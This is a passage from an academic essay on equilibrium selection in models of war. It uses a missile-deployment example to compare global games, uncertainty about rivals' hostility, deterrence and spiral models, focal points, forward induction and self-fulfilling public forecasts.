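If *s* is 2, state 1 attacks, because attacking is then better whatever state 2 does. If state 2 receives nothing, it puts the chance that *s* is 2 at 4/7, which is high enough to make it attack. If *s* is 0 and state 1 hears nothing back, there is an 80 per cent chance that its message never arrived. In that case state 2 will attack, so state 1 attacks too. The same 80 per cent applies at every later stage, so both states attack however many messages get through.

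Now suppose the alternative to 0 is −3 instead of 2. At −3, each state does better by holding fire whatever the other does, and the same chain of reasoning leads both to hold fire no matter how many messages get through.

After twenty messages, both states know that *s* is 0, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. An observer who asked them about all but the deepest levels would get the same answers in both cases, yet only one case leads to war.

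Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this can happen in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided that, for each action, some possible payoffs would make it best whatever the others did. If a player could rationally do several things, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rational choice. A change is small if it leaves the player's beliefs almost the same up to some high level. The only predictions that survive all such changes are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. With *t* at 4, neither "peace" nor "war" survives, so the predictions of payoff dominance and risk dominance both fail. With *t* at 6 and no extra payoff, "war" survives.

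The theorem also gives some support to people who think the question has an answer. Weinstein and Yildiz show that every situation with several rational choices has others arbitrarily close to it with only one. Perhaps any real situation, described in full, has only one rational choice. The question would then have an answer, but finding it would require knowing the governments' beliefs at every level. Weinstein and Yildiz think that players have probably only partly worked out their beliefs. If neither government has any belief at the twentieth level, beliefs at that level can't determine the answer.

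The theorem has critics. In both versions of the message game, the true value of *s* had only a 50 per cent chance at the start. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris consider only changes that leave the true payoffs almost certain from the start. Under that restriction, a nearby model can select the risk-dominant outcome but not the other one. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that in many real situations there was no initial stage at which the players agreed on the odds. This seems true of the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

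Penta (2013) objects that in many settings it is too demanding to assume that any action could, for some payoffs, be best whatever the others do. In the missile example, no value of *t* makes holding fire the better reply to an attack, so if the states are uncertain only about *t*, war is always an equilibrium. Attacking is always better when *t* is above 5, and if the states see *t* with very small private errors, step-by-step reasoning makes it the only rational choice whenever *t* is above 3. Below 3, peace and war both remain possible. War is then certain with the missiles and possible without them, so the deployment either causes the war or makes no difference. To conclude that it definitely causes the war, one has to assume that each state allows for a rival that would hold fire even if sure of being attacked.

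### Large uncertainty about the other side

Baliga and Sjöström doubt that tiny errors are a good model of conflict. As the errors vanish, each state becomes very sure of the other's payoffs, but real governments may be highly uncertain about how hostile their rivals are. Baliga and Sjöström show that large uncertainty can also leave a single equilibrium.

Suppose each state has an extra payoff from attacking, known only to itself. The two payoffs are independent and uniformly distributed between −4 and 4. Let *a* be the probability that the other state attacks. With the missiles deployed (*t* = 4), a state attacks when its extra payoff is above 1 − 3*a*, which happens with probability (3 + 3*a*)/8. In equilibrium this probability must equal *a*, so *a* = 0.6. Without the missiles, the equation is *a* = (1 + 5*a*)/8, so *a* = 1/3. Each equation has only one solution, and the deployment raises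 the chance that at least one state attacks from 0.56 to 0.84. In the mixed equilibrium, the deployment lowers that chance from 0.84 to 0.56, though it is a coincidence that the figures match.

This is probably more believable than a certain switch from peace to war, but the result depends on how uncertain the states are. If the extra payoffs lie between −3 and 3, the chance of an attack rises from 0 to 0.89. If they lie between −½ and ½, no state is hostile enough to attack a rival it trusts, or peaceful enough to hold fire against one it expects to attack. Peace and war are then both equilibria again, with or without the missiles.

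## Models in which the same arms deter or provoke

Wohlstetter and the supporters of the Thor and Jupiter bases disagreed about whether weapons would deter a rival from attacking or frighten it into attacking, a question that arises whenever a state acquires them. Formal models of conflict give different answers, partly because they rest on different assumptions about equilibrium.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack can lead to "a downright reversal" of the usual advice on disarmament. Suppose two states each need about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both states have 200 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them leaves its victim with about 100, which is barely enough. If both have 400, the victim keeps about 200. A treaty that cut both arsenals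 from 400 to 200 could therefore make a surprise attack more tempting.

Robert Jervis later contrasted two accounts of how wars begin, which an MIT OpenCourseWare handout compares. In the spiral model, a state arms or threatens its rival in the hope that it will give way, but the rival is mainly afraid and arms in return. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the hope of satisfying its rival, but the rival is an aggressor and sees them as a sign of weakness. In both models, war results from a false expectation about how the other side will respond, but the policy implications are opposite. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who describes the First World War as an unwanted spiral and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

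### Weapons and the fear of being attacked first

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008; final version 2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, asked why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. In their model, two groups choose in every period between peace and attack. While both are peaceful, each gets a benefit *π* per period. The game ends as soon as either attacks, so they call it an exit game. A group that attacks a peaceful opponent gets *F*, its victim gets *S*, and if both attack at once each gets *W*. They assume that *F* > *W* > *S*. If the groups discount each future period by a factor *δ*, permanent peace is worth *π*/(1 − *δ*).

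Suppose first that the payoffs are common knowledge. Peace is then an equilibrium if and only if

*F* ≤ *π*/(1 − *δ*).

The payoffs *W* and *S* do not matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack.

Now suppose that *π* varies a little and each group sees it with a small private error. One group may then be peaceful while the other attacks, so each has to consider what it would lose as the victim. By the reasoning used in global games, peace between equally armed groups survives as the errors vanish only if

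*F* + *W* − *S* < *π*/(1 − *δ*).

The new term, *W* − *S*, is what a group gains by attacking an opponent that is going to attack anyway. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this the preemptive motive, and the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent the predatory motive. The preemptive motive matters even when the errors are so small that a group almost never catches the other by surprise.

In the missile example, permanent peace corresponds to 5, *F* to *t*, *W* to 2 and *S* to 0. The first condition is then the familiar one that *t* be at most 5, which still holds after the deployment. The second requires *t* to be below 3, the point at which risk dominance switches from peace to war, so with private errors the deployment makes peace impossible. (Strictly, the model requires *t* to start slightly above 2.)

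Chassang and Padro i Miquel study a different kind of weapon from these missiles. They assume that an equal increase in arms on both sides makes conflict worse for everyone, including the attacker. The table gives an example in which permanent peace is again worth 5.

| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | Peace possible if payoffs are common knowledge? | *F* + *W* − *S* | Peace possible with private errors? |
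|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | Yes | 4.5 | Yes |
| More | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | Yes | 5.5 | No |
| Nuclear | −18 | −19 | −20 | Yes | −17 | Yes |

Every increase in weapons lowers *F*. If the payoffs are common knowledge, more weapons therefore always make peace easier to sustain, because a smaller benefit from peace is enough. With private errors, going from few weapons to more is dangerous because the added weapons do much more harm to the victim of a surprise attack than to a group that attacks at the same time as its opponent. Nuclear weapons ruin both groups whoever strikes first, so neither gains much from preemption.

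A more detailed version of the model shows when an ordinary build-up is dangerous. Striking first multiplies the effect of a group's weapons by a factor greater than 1, and being caught by surprise multiplies it by a factor less than 1. If every extra weapon does the same damage, an equal build-up helps peace only when the attacker's factor is less than 1 plus the victim's factor. Factors of 1.5 and 0.75 meet this condition, but factors of 2 and 0.5 do not. A build-up is especially dangerous when the damage rises steeply, as it might when machine guns replace traditional weapons.

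The effect of military inequality also depends on whether the payoffs are common knowledge. If they are, making one side stronger always makes peace harder to sustain, because it increases that side's temptation to attack. With private errors, inequality can help. Peace then requires the product of what each side would lose by breaking it to exceed the product of the two preemptive motives. For two equal states with *t* at 4, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4, so peace fails. Suppose instead that *F*, *W* and *S* are 4.5, 4.4 and 4.2 for a strong state and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for a weak one. The products are then 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so peace survives. Neither side gains much by striking first, because the strong state does well in a war and the weak one does badly, whoever strikes first.

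Promising to send peacekeepers who would arrive late can also have opposite effects. When the payoffs are common knowledge, the promise makes peace harder to sustain, because the prospect of a long war deters attackers. When each side observes the payoffs with some private error, the promise can make peace easier to sustain, because it reduces what the victim of a surprise attack stands to lose.

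### Studying only the most peaceful equilibrium

These results all concern whether peace *can* be an equilibrium. Because *W* is greater than *S*, attacking is always the better reply to an attack, so there is always an equilibrium in which both groups attack at once. Chassang and Padro i Miquel acknowledge this and ask when peace can be sustained. They find that weapons always deter when payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that weapons make a peaceful equilibrium easier to sustain, but the groups may not be in that equilibrium. An analyst who studied the worst equilibrium instead would conclude that weapons never prevent a war and make every war more destructive.

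Private errors also leave the warlike equilibrium in place, though they can eliminate the peaceful one. The groups are unsure only about *π*, and no value of *π* makes restraint the better reply to an attack. Penta raised this kind of case against the general theorem about beliefs.

The finding that weapons provoke war is firmer than the finding that they deter it. In the table, moving from few weapons to more removes the peaceful equilibrium, so it leads to war if the groups would otherwise have been at peace. Moving from more weapons to nuclear ones makes peace possible again, but the groups may still fight, depending on which equilibrium they play.

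### Uncertainty about how hostile the other side is

Baliga and Sjöström look for conditions that leave only one equilibrium, whether peaceful or not. In their model, each state has an extra payoff from attacking that only it knows. A state gains 7 − *t* more from attacking when it is sure the other will attack than when it is sure the other will not. If the two states' extra payoffs are independent and the probability density of each is everywhere below 1/(7 − *t*), there is only one equilibrium.

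For payoffs spread evenly over a range, this means the range must be wider than 5 without the missiles and wider than 3 with them. A rise of one percentage point in the chance that one state attacks then raises the other's chance of attacking by less than one point, so at most one level of fear can sustain itself. Narrower ranges may or may not allow several equilibria.

War can be the only equilibrium even when few states want it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a "Hobbesian trap", in which everyone attacks although very few would attack a neighbour they trusted. Suppose that the missiles are in place and each state's extra payoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 1.1. Only states with an extra payoff above 1, about 3 per cent of possible states, would attack a rival that was sure not to attack. But a state just below 1 attacks because its rival might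 be one of them, which gives states slightly further down a reason to attack too. As in a global game, this reasoning continues until even a state at −2 attacks, so war is certain. Without the missiles, even the most hostile state would not attack a rival it trusted, and peace and war are both equilibria. The deployment therefore leads to war if the states would otherwise have been at peace.

Fear causes the attacks in this case because the acts are strategic complements. Large uncertainty can also leave a single equilibrium when the acts are strategic substitutes, but the advice about arms is then reversed, because looking tough makes the rival more cautious instead of frightening it into attacking. The effect of political messages also differs between the two cases. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, report from their earlier work that an extremist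 can set off a conflict with a message that spreads fear when acts are complements, and that a pacifist can prevent one by persuading one side to back down when they are substitutes. Even when the equilibrium is unique, an analyst has to know whether the acts are complements or substitutes to predict the outcome.

### When a costlier war makes conflict more likely

The 2019 paper, published in 2020, shows that weapons that make war worse for both sides need not make conflict less likely, even if fear of surprise attack plays no part. Two states each hold part of a disputed territory, and each can challenge the other by claiming a larger share. If only one makes a challenge, the other may concede or fight. If both do, neither can retreat, and conflict follows. Each state knows how much the act of challenging would hurt it, but the other does not, and this uncertainty is large enough to leave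 a single equilibrium.

When war is more costly, challenging another state is more dangerous if that state also makes a challenge, but more rewarding if it doesn't, because it will concede more to avoid war. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, with two equal states, the second effect is stronger until a state would rather concede the whole territory than fight. Up to that point, raising the cost of war makes conflict more likely. Beyond it, there is nothing more to concede, so raising the cost further makes conflict less likely.

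Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each state and a share *x* is worth √*x*. Each state starts with half, and striking first brings no military advantage. The private cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative cost might mean that a challenge is popular at home.

| Cost of war to each state | Largest share the other state will concede | Chance of conflict |
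|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 per cent | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 96 per cent | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | Everything | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | Everything | 0.22 |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel also found that moderately destructive weapons can be more dangerous than very destructive ones, but for a different reason. In their model such weapons make each side more afraid of being attacked, whereas in this one they make each side bolder because it expects the other to give way. Under either model, a government that knew its new weapons would make war worse would also need to know how bad a war already was to tell whether they would make conflict more likely.

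### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

States may also fight because they are mistaken about what a rival has done. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is a state's uncertainty about its rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is its imperfect observation of the rival's actions, and misunderstanding is its uncertainty about what the rival has perceived or how much the rival trusts it.

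The first model includes only mistrust. Each state is either "normal", with stag hunt payoffs, or "bad", which means it always attacks, and both choose at the same time. As in the missile example, normal states can be at peace only if each puts the chance that the other is bad at no more than 0.6 without the missiles, or 1/3 with them. War is an equilibrium at every level of mistrust. If both states put the chance at 0.1, peace and war are both possible with or without the missiles.

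The result changes if one state moves first and the other sees its move imperfectly. Suppose each state thinks the other has a 0.1 chance of being bad, and a friendly act looks aggressive one time in ten, while an aggressive act always looks aggressive. If the first state expected war, it would get 2 by attacking. By not attacking, it would get 5 whenever its rival was normal and saw the move correctly, for an average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. War between normal states is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

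The missiles still matter when the second state sees something that looks like an attack. If normal states hold fire, that state should use Bayes' rule to put the chance that the first state is bad at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. This is below the limit of 0.6 for attacking without the missiles but above the limit of 1/3 with them, so the second state attacks only if the missiles are deployed. Between two normal states, the deployment therefore raises the chance of war from 0 to 0.1, and this result does not depend on a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

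This answer depends on the order of moves and on the second state usually seeing the first's action correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that multiple equilibria can return if misperceptions are frequent enough. They also study states that meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. If both can see when a misperception has occurred, normal states eventually learn to trust each other. If misperceptions are private, a state can't tell whether its rival's apparent hostility is real or a response to a friendly act that the rival misread. Both may then stop learning and stay in conflict permanently. If the states remember only the recent past, periods of conflict and peace can alternate. These results assume that each state cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to act friendly now to learn about its rival.

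### War between fully informed states

States that care about the future can fight even when they know everything about each other. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, deliberately made assumptions that favour peace. Two states, neither with any private information, take turns proposing how to divide some benefits. After each rejected offer, they may fight or stay at peace until the next one. Fighting brings only costs, so both prefer peace, which is also an equilibrium.

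In some equilibria, the two states still fight for some time before they settle. Several divisions can be equilibrium settlements, and some are much worse for one side than others. Each state keeps fighting because stopping early would lead both to expect the settlement it likes least.

Suppose two states share benefits of 10, which they now divide equally, and each can guarantee itself only 1 per round while the other is fighting it as hard as it can. If they are very patient, equilibrium settlements can give the first state anything from about 3 to about 7. The states could fight for ten rounds and then agree to return to 5 each. If they discount each round by 1 per cent and get nothing while they fight, this plan is worth about 4.5 to each. A state that abandoned it would expect a settlement worth only about 3, so both keep fighting.

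More destructive weapons widen the range of possible settlements. If each state could guarantee itself only 0 instead of 1 during the fighting, the range would run from about 2.5 to 7.5. The wider range gives each state more to fear from an early settlement, but an immediate peaceful settlement is still an equilibrium, so the model does not determine whether the weapons lead to war.

Slantchev applies this reasoning to the Vietnam War, in which both sides thought that ending the fighting early would give the other an advantage in negotiations. He admits that the theory is hard to test because it has so many equilibria. For the same reason, the model is better at explaining how a war could happen than at predicting one. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) class the model among explanations in which states fail to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium. They contrast it with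 the more common explanation of war between fully informed states, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is strong.

### Whether realistic uncertainty removes the problem

A defender of single-equilibrium models can reply that they include the doubts real governments have about their rivals, so nobody has to choose an equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström write that with significant uncertainty about payoffs, "the indeterminacies disappear". On this view, P4 seems true only because the description of the situation is incomplete.

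This reply is strong when the uncertainty is large. In the earlier case with extra payoffs between −4 and 4, each state attacked with probability 0.6 once the missiles were in place. Lowering the whole range by 0.1 reduces that probability only to 0.58, so an analyst who misjudges the range slightly will still be nearly right.

The reply is much weaker near the Hobbesian trap. With payoffs between −2 and 1.1, war was certain after the deployment. Suppose we lower that range by 0.1, to between −2.1 and 1. Then no state would attack a rival it was sure would hold fire, and about 3 per cent of states would hold fire even if they were sure of being attacked. These few cautious states reassure slightly less cautious ones, and in the only equilibrium every state holds fire. The condition for uniqueness is met in both cases, but a shift of 0.1 changes the prediction from certain war to certain peace.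 Probably no intelligence service could measure a rival's hostility that precisely.

The states must also agree on the probabilities. Baliga and Sjöström assume that both know the distribution of possible hostility, and that each knows the other knows it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume the same about the level of mistrust. These assumptions are more realistic than assuming each government knows the other's payoffs, but two hostile governments may well disagree about how often states like them are aggressive, or not know what the other believes about it.

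Uncertainty on one side may not be enough to rule out multiple equilibria. Baliga and Sjöström note that several equilibria can return in the dispute over territory if everyone knows that one state is an opportunist, meaning that it will challenge only if it expects the other not to. Either state may then be the one that backs down. Such one-sided uncertainty could arise when an open government faces a secretive one. In games like chicken, multiple equilibria can also return if the two sides' hostility is closely correlated, for example because both depend on the value of the same oil field.

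The prediction also depends on what the states can do before they attack. *Causes of War* describes a version of a model by Andrew Kydd in which states first choose whether to mobilise, and only those that have mobilised can attack. If we add this step to the example with payoffs between −2 and 1.1, and keep the payoffs and the uncertainty the same, the chance of war falls from 1 to about 0.07 in the symmetric equilibrium. A state that does not mobilise shows that it is peaceful, and it risks an attack only from the 3 per cent of rivals that would attack anyone.

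*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) obtains predictions differently, from a game in which the states move in turn and know each other's payoffs. A defender chooses its conventional forces, a challenger decides whether to challenge it, and the defender then decides whether to fight. The risk that the fighting will turn nuclear can reduce the forces needed to deter a challenge, because it makes war worse for the challenger. It can also increase them, because the defender needs a better chance of winning to be willing to fight. Only the defender can arm in this model, and Schram notes that some results might not hold if the challenger could arm too.

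Choosing which models to study can have some of the same effect as a selection rule. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on games with no completely peaceful equilibrium, and mention Slantchev's model as an instructive one that has both completely peaceful equilibria and equilibria that are not. This focus is reasonable in a survey of why wars happen, but it makes the games in the survey an unrepresentative sample of the crises in which a government might acquire weapons.

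## When the action or a public verdict selects the equilibrium

A natural reply to P4, the premise that nothing in the situation picks an equilibrium, is that the action itself may do so. Governments study a rival's move for signs of what the rival will do next. If both sides interpret the move the same way, they may expect the same equilibrium. A public statement about the move, such as an official warning that it means war, can have a similar effect.

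### The river

A focal point is an equilibrium that players expect because something in their shared history or surroundings draws attention to it. Schelling tested the idea with a map. Each person commanded one of two armies and, without communicating with the other commander, drew the line that their troops would occupy. Both wanted as much land as possible, but the armies would fight if the lines overlapped or left a large gap. Almost any line is an equilibrium if both commanders choose it.

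The map had several roads but only one river. Of the 22 people commanding one army, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those commanding the other. The remaining 15 people drew 14 different lines, and 55 of the 56 possible pairs of opposing commanders among them would have ended in a fight.

Schelling thought that a river also matters when armies can see each other move. An army that stops at the river can expect the enemy to believe it will stay there. If it crosses, it has no equally obvious place to stop, so the enemy has reason to think it will keep going.

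The same advance can therefore lead to war on one map but not on another, even if the payoffs are the same. Suppose an army moves forward ten miles, which takes it to the river on one map and five miles beyond it on the other. The land is equally valuable on both maps, and the payoffs are those of the missile example with *t* at 4, so the defender holds fire only if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other side will. If stopping at the river makes the defender 90 per cent confident, it holds fire. If crossing the river leaves it only 30 per cent confident, it attacks, because attacking is then worth 2.6 and holding fire 1.5.

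Schelling saw similar limits in the Korean War. The 38th parallel was a strong focal point for a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist", because an army could advance to it without seeming determined to go further. Both sides could also recognise the difference between atomic weapons and all others, but they would have found it much harder to agree tacitly on a limit to the size of atomic weapons. By the same reasoning, the first missiles in an allied country may alarm a rival more than the same number added later to an existing base.

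### Whether such facts settle the question

Like the taxi ride in the quarrel over the $20 note, the river is part of the situation but not of the payoff table, so P4 can fail once we include it. If there is only one such clue and both sides read it the same way, we can say whether the advance would lead to war without assuming payoff dominance or risk dominance.

A fuller description doesn't always help, though. Schelling found that most people chose the house on a map with one house and many crossroads, but the crossroads on a map with one crossroads and many houses. He also asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax of $25 without talking. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people in both groups chose an equal split instead. An analyst who knew only the incomes would have predicted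 the wrong equilibrium.

Two sides may also disagree about what a move means. Myerson gives the example of Melos, an island of Dorian Greeks that Athens wanted to subdue. Athens might have had a reputation for subjugating every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled, and either reputation could have been part of an equilibrium. The Melians hoped that Athens would accept the narrower reputation and spare them. The Athenians believed that the other islands thought Athens meant to rule them all and would revolt if Melos stayed free, so they destroyed it. Whether sparing Melos would have led to a revolt depended on how the other islands understood Athenian policy, and the Athenians may have been wrong about that.

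Myerson thinks modern borders work in a similar way. A country may respond forcefully to a tiny incursion because a weak response could lead others to expect it to give up much more. But if its neighbour believes the border is somewhere else, the neighbour will see this defence as an attack.

### Giving up a safe payoff

Forward induction is a more formal way to infer a player's intentions from an action. The observer assumes that the player acted rationally and asks what the player must expect to happen next.

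Suppose that, before the missile game begins, state 1 refuses a neutrality treaty that would guarantee it a payoff of 3. If there are no missiles, *t* is 2, so attacking would give state 1 only 2 whatever its rival did. Refusing makes sense only if state 1 intends to hold fire and thinks its rival at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. A rival that follows this reasoning will hold fire too, since that gives it 5 instead of 2. State 1 can foresee this, so it refuses the treaty and gets 5. War is still an equilibrium of the game that follows, but the refusal gives both states a reason not to expect it.

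The missiles weaken this inference. With *t* at 4, state 1 might refuse the treaty because it is planning a surprise attack. If it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold fire, attacking is worth 3.2 on average, while signing the treaty and holding fire are each worth 3. Attacking is better than holding fire only if state 1 is less than 2/3 confident that its rival will hold fire, and an attack is then worth less than 10/3, or about 3.33. Refusing would therefore prove that state 1 meant to hold fire only if the treaty were worth more than 10/3. Peace and war are equilibria with or without the missiles, but deploying them can still matter because it makes the same refusal harder to interpret.

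Govindan and Wilson (2009) make a principled case for forward induction in *On Forward Induction*. They prove that in nearly all two-player games, an outcome satisfies forward induction if it remains an equilibrium outcome however one writes down the same strategic situation. But the inference also requires the rival to keep explaining surprising moves as rational whenever it can. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, express this as "strong belief", meaning that a player keeps a belief as long as it is consistent with what has happened.

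They show that a convention can block the inference. In their example, Bob can take a safe payoff or enter a game in which he and Ann both want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Without a convention, entering shows that Bob expects the equilibrium he prefers, and Ann goes along with it. But if everyone takes it for granted that Ann will try for her own favourite, a rational Bob would stay out. If he entered anyway, Ann could not explain it as a rational choice, so she would learn nothing about what he would do next. Similarly, if everyone took it for granted that rivals always attack, refusing the treaty would look like a mistake.

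The rival must also know that state 1 turned something down. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes this point about a company that enters a market when it could have earned a safe profit elsewhere. The incumbent can't tell whether its competitor chose to enter or was there all along. If the second possibility is likely enough, forward induction no longer applies. Likewise, a rival that never heard about a secret treaty offer would learn nothing from the refusal.

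Chance events can weaken the inference even if everyone knows about the offer. Suppose there are no missiles, and both states expect to take their cue from some public event after the refusal, such as a foreign election. They will play the peace equilibrium if one party wins, which has a probability of 1/3, and the war equilibrium otherwise. Refusing is then worth

1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3,

which is exactly what the treaty is worth. State 1 might refuse because it is indifferent, and the refusal would no longer show that it intended to hold fire. Gul and Pearce (1992), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, proved that when players can use such events, forward induction cannot rule out any outcome of an equilibrium that remains an equilibrium at every later stage. Their result covers a broad class of games, though it is doubtful that governments would really let an unrelated election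 decide between peace and war.

A rival may also be able to signal, and *Signaling future actions* points out that this counter-signalling can undo the effect of giving up an option. This objection is probably stronger in the rival-claimants game, where each player wants to signal that the other should give way, than in a stag hunt, where both want to signal peace.

Experiments give forward induction only limited support. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player choose between taking a guaranteed payoff and playing a game like Ann and Bob's. The option changed how people played, but partly because offering it to only one player created a focal point.

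### Policies that reveal what their maker knows

An action can also reveal what a government knows. This matters in global games, where small private errors about the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium, as in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023). In *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan found that multiple equilibria return when a policy-maker moves first and knows what the other players see only with error.

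Suppose a central bank with a strength between 0 and 1 is defending a fixed exchange rate. The rate collapses if the share of speculators who attack it exceeds the bank's strength. An attack costs a speculator half of what a successful one brings in. If the bank cannot respond, global-games reasoning leaves one equilibrium, in which the rate collapses if the bank's strength is below 0.5.

Now suppose the bank can raise interest rates at a cost to itself of 0.3, and that the value it places on surviving without an attack equals its strength. A bank with a strength of 0.2 would not pay 0.3 to survive, so a rise in interest rates suggests that the bank's strength is at least 0.3. If speculators treat the rise as a reason to hold back, a bank with a strength of 0.4 raises rates and survives. If they don't, raising rates would waste money, so the bank leaves rates unchanged and the exchange rate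 collapses. Both patterns can be equilibria. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan call this a "policy trap", because the bank's best policy depends on how the market will interpret it.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) finds a similar problem in another coordination game, where the same message can have several interpretations. This is a serious difficulty for the reply to P4. A rival might see the missiles as a sign that their owner is frightened and likely to strike, or that it feels secure enough to wait. If each reading leads to behaviour that confirms it, an analyst has to find out which reading the two governments share to know which equilibrium will follow.

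### Verdicts that come true

Players who cannot agree on how to interpret a situation may turn to a third party. In the rival-claimants game, Myerson imagines the two players asking a friend to decide who should have the asset, and the friend tosses a coin. If player 1 wins, player 2 defers for fear of a clash, and player 1 claims the asset with confidence. The decision becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy" although the friend has no power to enforce it.

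In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argues that law can work the same way, independently of any punishment it threatens. When a bystander directs cars at a blocked junction, drivers obey because they expect the others to obey, even if they don't think the bystander has the right to give orders. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police to enforce their judgments. McAdams suggests that the judgments still mattered partly because each side expected the winner to insist and the loser to give way.

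A public verdict about an action can also have this effect. Suppose that the missiles are in place and each state is 80 per cent confident that the other will hold fire. Both hold fire, since holding fire is worth 4 and attacking is worth 3.6. An institute that both governments trust then announces that the deployment will lead to war. Let *q* be the probability each state assigns to the other attacking because of the announcement. If the other ignores it, the chance that it holds fire is still 0.8, so each state's confidence falls to 0.8(1 − *q*). If *q* is above 1/6, this is below the threshold of 2/3, so both states attack and the announcement proves correct.

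Without the missiles, the threshold is 0.4, so the same announcement would cause a war only if *q* were above 1/2. The missiles therefore make it easier for a prediction of war to cause one.

An announcement of peace can also come true. If each state begins only 50 per cent confident that the other will hold fire, both attack when the missiles are in place. If the institute announces that the deployment will not lead to war, each state's confidence rises to 0.5 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is now the probability that the other holds fire because of the announcement. Both hold fire if *q* is above 1/3.

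Belief in a theory of equilibrium selection can make it true in the same way. According to Myerson, Schelling replied to Harsanyi that any theorist could see his own theory as self-enforcing once people generally accepted it. If both governments' advisers believed in risk dominance, they would expect an attack after the deployment and recommend attacking first. Advisers who had all been trained in payoff dominance would recommend restraint, and their forecasts would be just as accurate.

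### Why accuracy is weak evidence

In the case where each state began 80 per cent confident, both would have held fire after the deployment if the institute had said nothing. The institute could cite the war as proof that it was right about the missiles, but its forecast came true only because it was announced, and it was not a correct judgement of the situation the institute was assessing.

A long record of accurate forecasts has the same weakness. McAdams writes that officials whose statements create focal points may "appear to predict behavioral change but are actually causing such change." People notice that behaviour tends to follow these officials' announcements, so they pay more attention to the next one, which makes it more likely to come true.

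One could test a forecaster's judgement by comparing its published forecasts with forecasts it kept sealed until the crisis was over, since a sealed forecast can't change anyone's expectations. Cases with only one equilibrium would also help. When *t* is 6, a rational state attacks even if it is sure that the other will hold fire, so a forecast of peace would fail however much the governments trusted the forecaster.

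A public forecast can make itself false. In the rival-claimants game, suppose a trusted body announces that both players will claim. Each player who believes this does better by deferring, so neither claims and there is no clash. Myerson explains in his work on language that words can change what rational players do only if there are several equilibria, and then only by directing the players towards one of them. In the missile example, the body could announce mutual restraint or mutual attack, but if it announced that one state would attack and the other hold fire, the intended victim would have a reason to attack.

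A warning before the action can also be hard to assess. If an institute says that a deployment would mean war and the government cancels the deployment, the peace that follows doesn't show whether the warning prevented a war or there was no danger.

### Warnings and credible restraint

A government's warning deters a rival only if the rival expects better treatment when it complies. According to *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018), the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of carrying it out after a provocation minus the probability of carrying it out without one. If a rival puts these at 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.8. If a public verdict convinces it that war is certain whatever it does, both probabilities become 1 and the difference is zero. The rival then has no reason to hold back, and in the missile example it has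 a good reason to attack.

Myerson thinks that powerful countries often find it harder to convince others of their restraint than of their willingness to fight. They can gain credibility if outside observers publicly judge their conduct. These observers should be independent enough to criticise the country when it breaks its word, but not so hostile that they would never admit it had kept its word. Their judgements also have to match what the rival understands. If such observers said that the owner of the new missiles had kept its past promises, this might do more for peace than the owner's own assurances, because the owner would risk their public criticism by striking first.

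### When a verdict has no effect

An announcement affects only those who hear about it. McAdams argues that laws are good at creating focal points partly because they are public, so people can expect others to know about them. In the missile example, publicity matters more for a verdict of peace than for one of war. If only one government hears a verdict of war and believes it, that government attacks, which is enough for conflict. If only one hears a verdict of peace, it may hold fire while the other attacks.

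The audience also has to believe the announcement, or at least believe that others will act on it. They don't need to trust the speaker's wisdom, as the bystander at the junction shows, but it must be clear whose verdict counts. Myerson notes that the loser of a coin toss may want another toss or a different judge, so arbitration works only if both sides agree on who has jurisdiction and when a decision is final. If one respected institute predicts war and another predicts peace, each government may follow the one it already agrees with.

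A stronger cue can also override the announcement. McAdams describes an experiment in which pairs of players could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When an arbiter always recommended the same unequal division, more than half of the players ignored the recommendation and stayed with 5 and 5. When the arbiter alternated between the two unequal divisions, so that each side took turns getting more, everyone eventually followed the recommendations. Two governments with a long history of peace or of fighting might likewise ignore a single prediction of the opposite.

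## Evidence on which equilibrium is played

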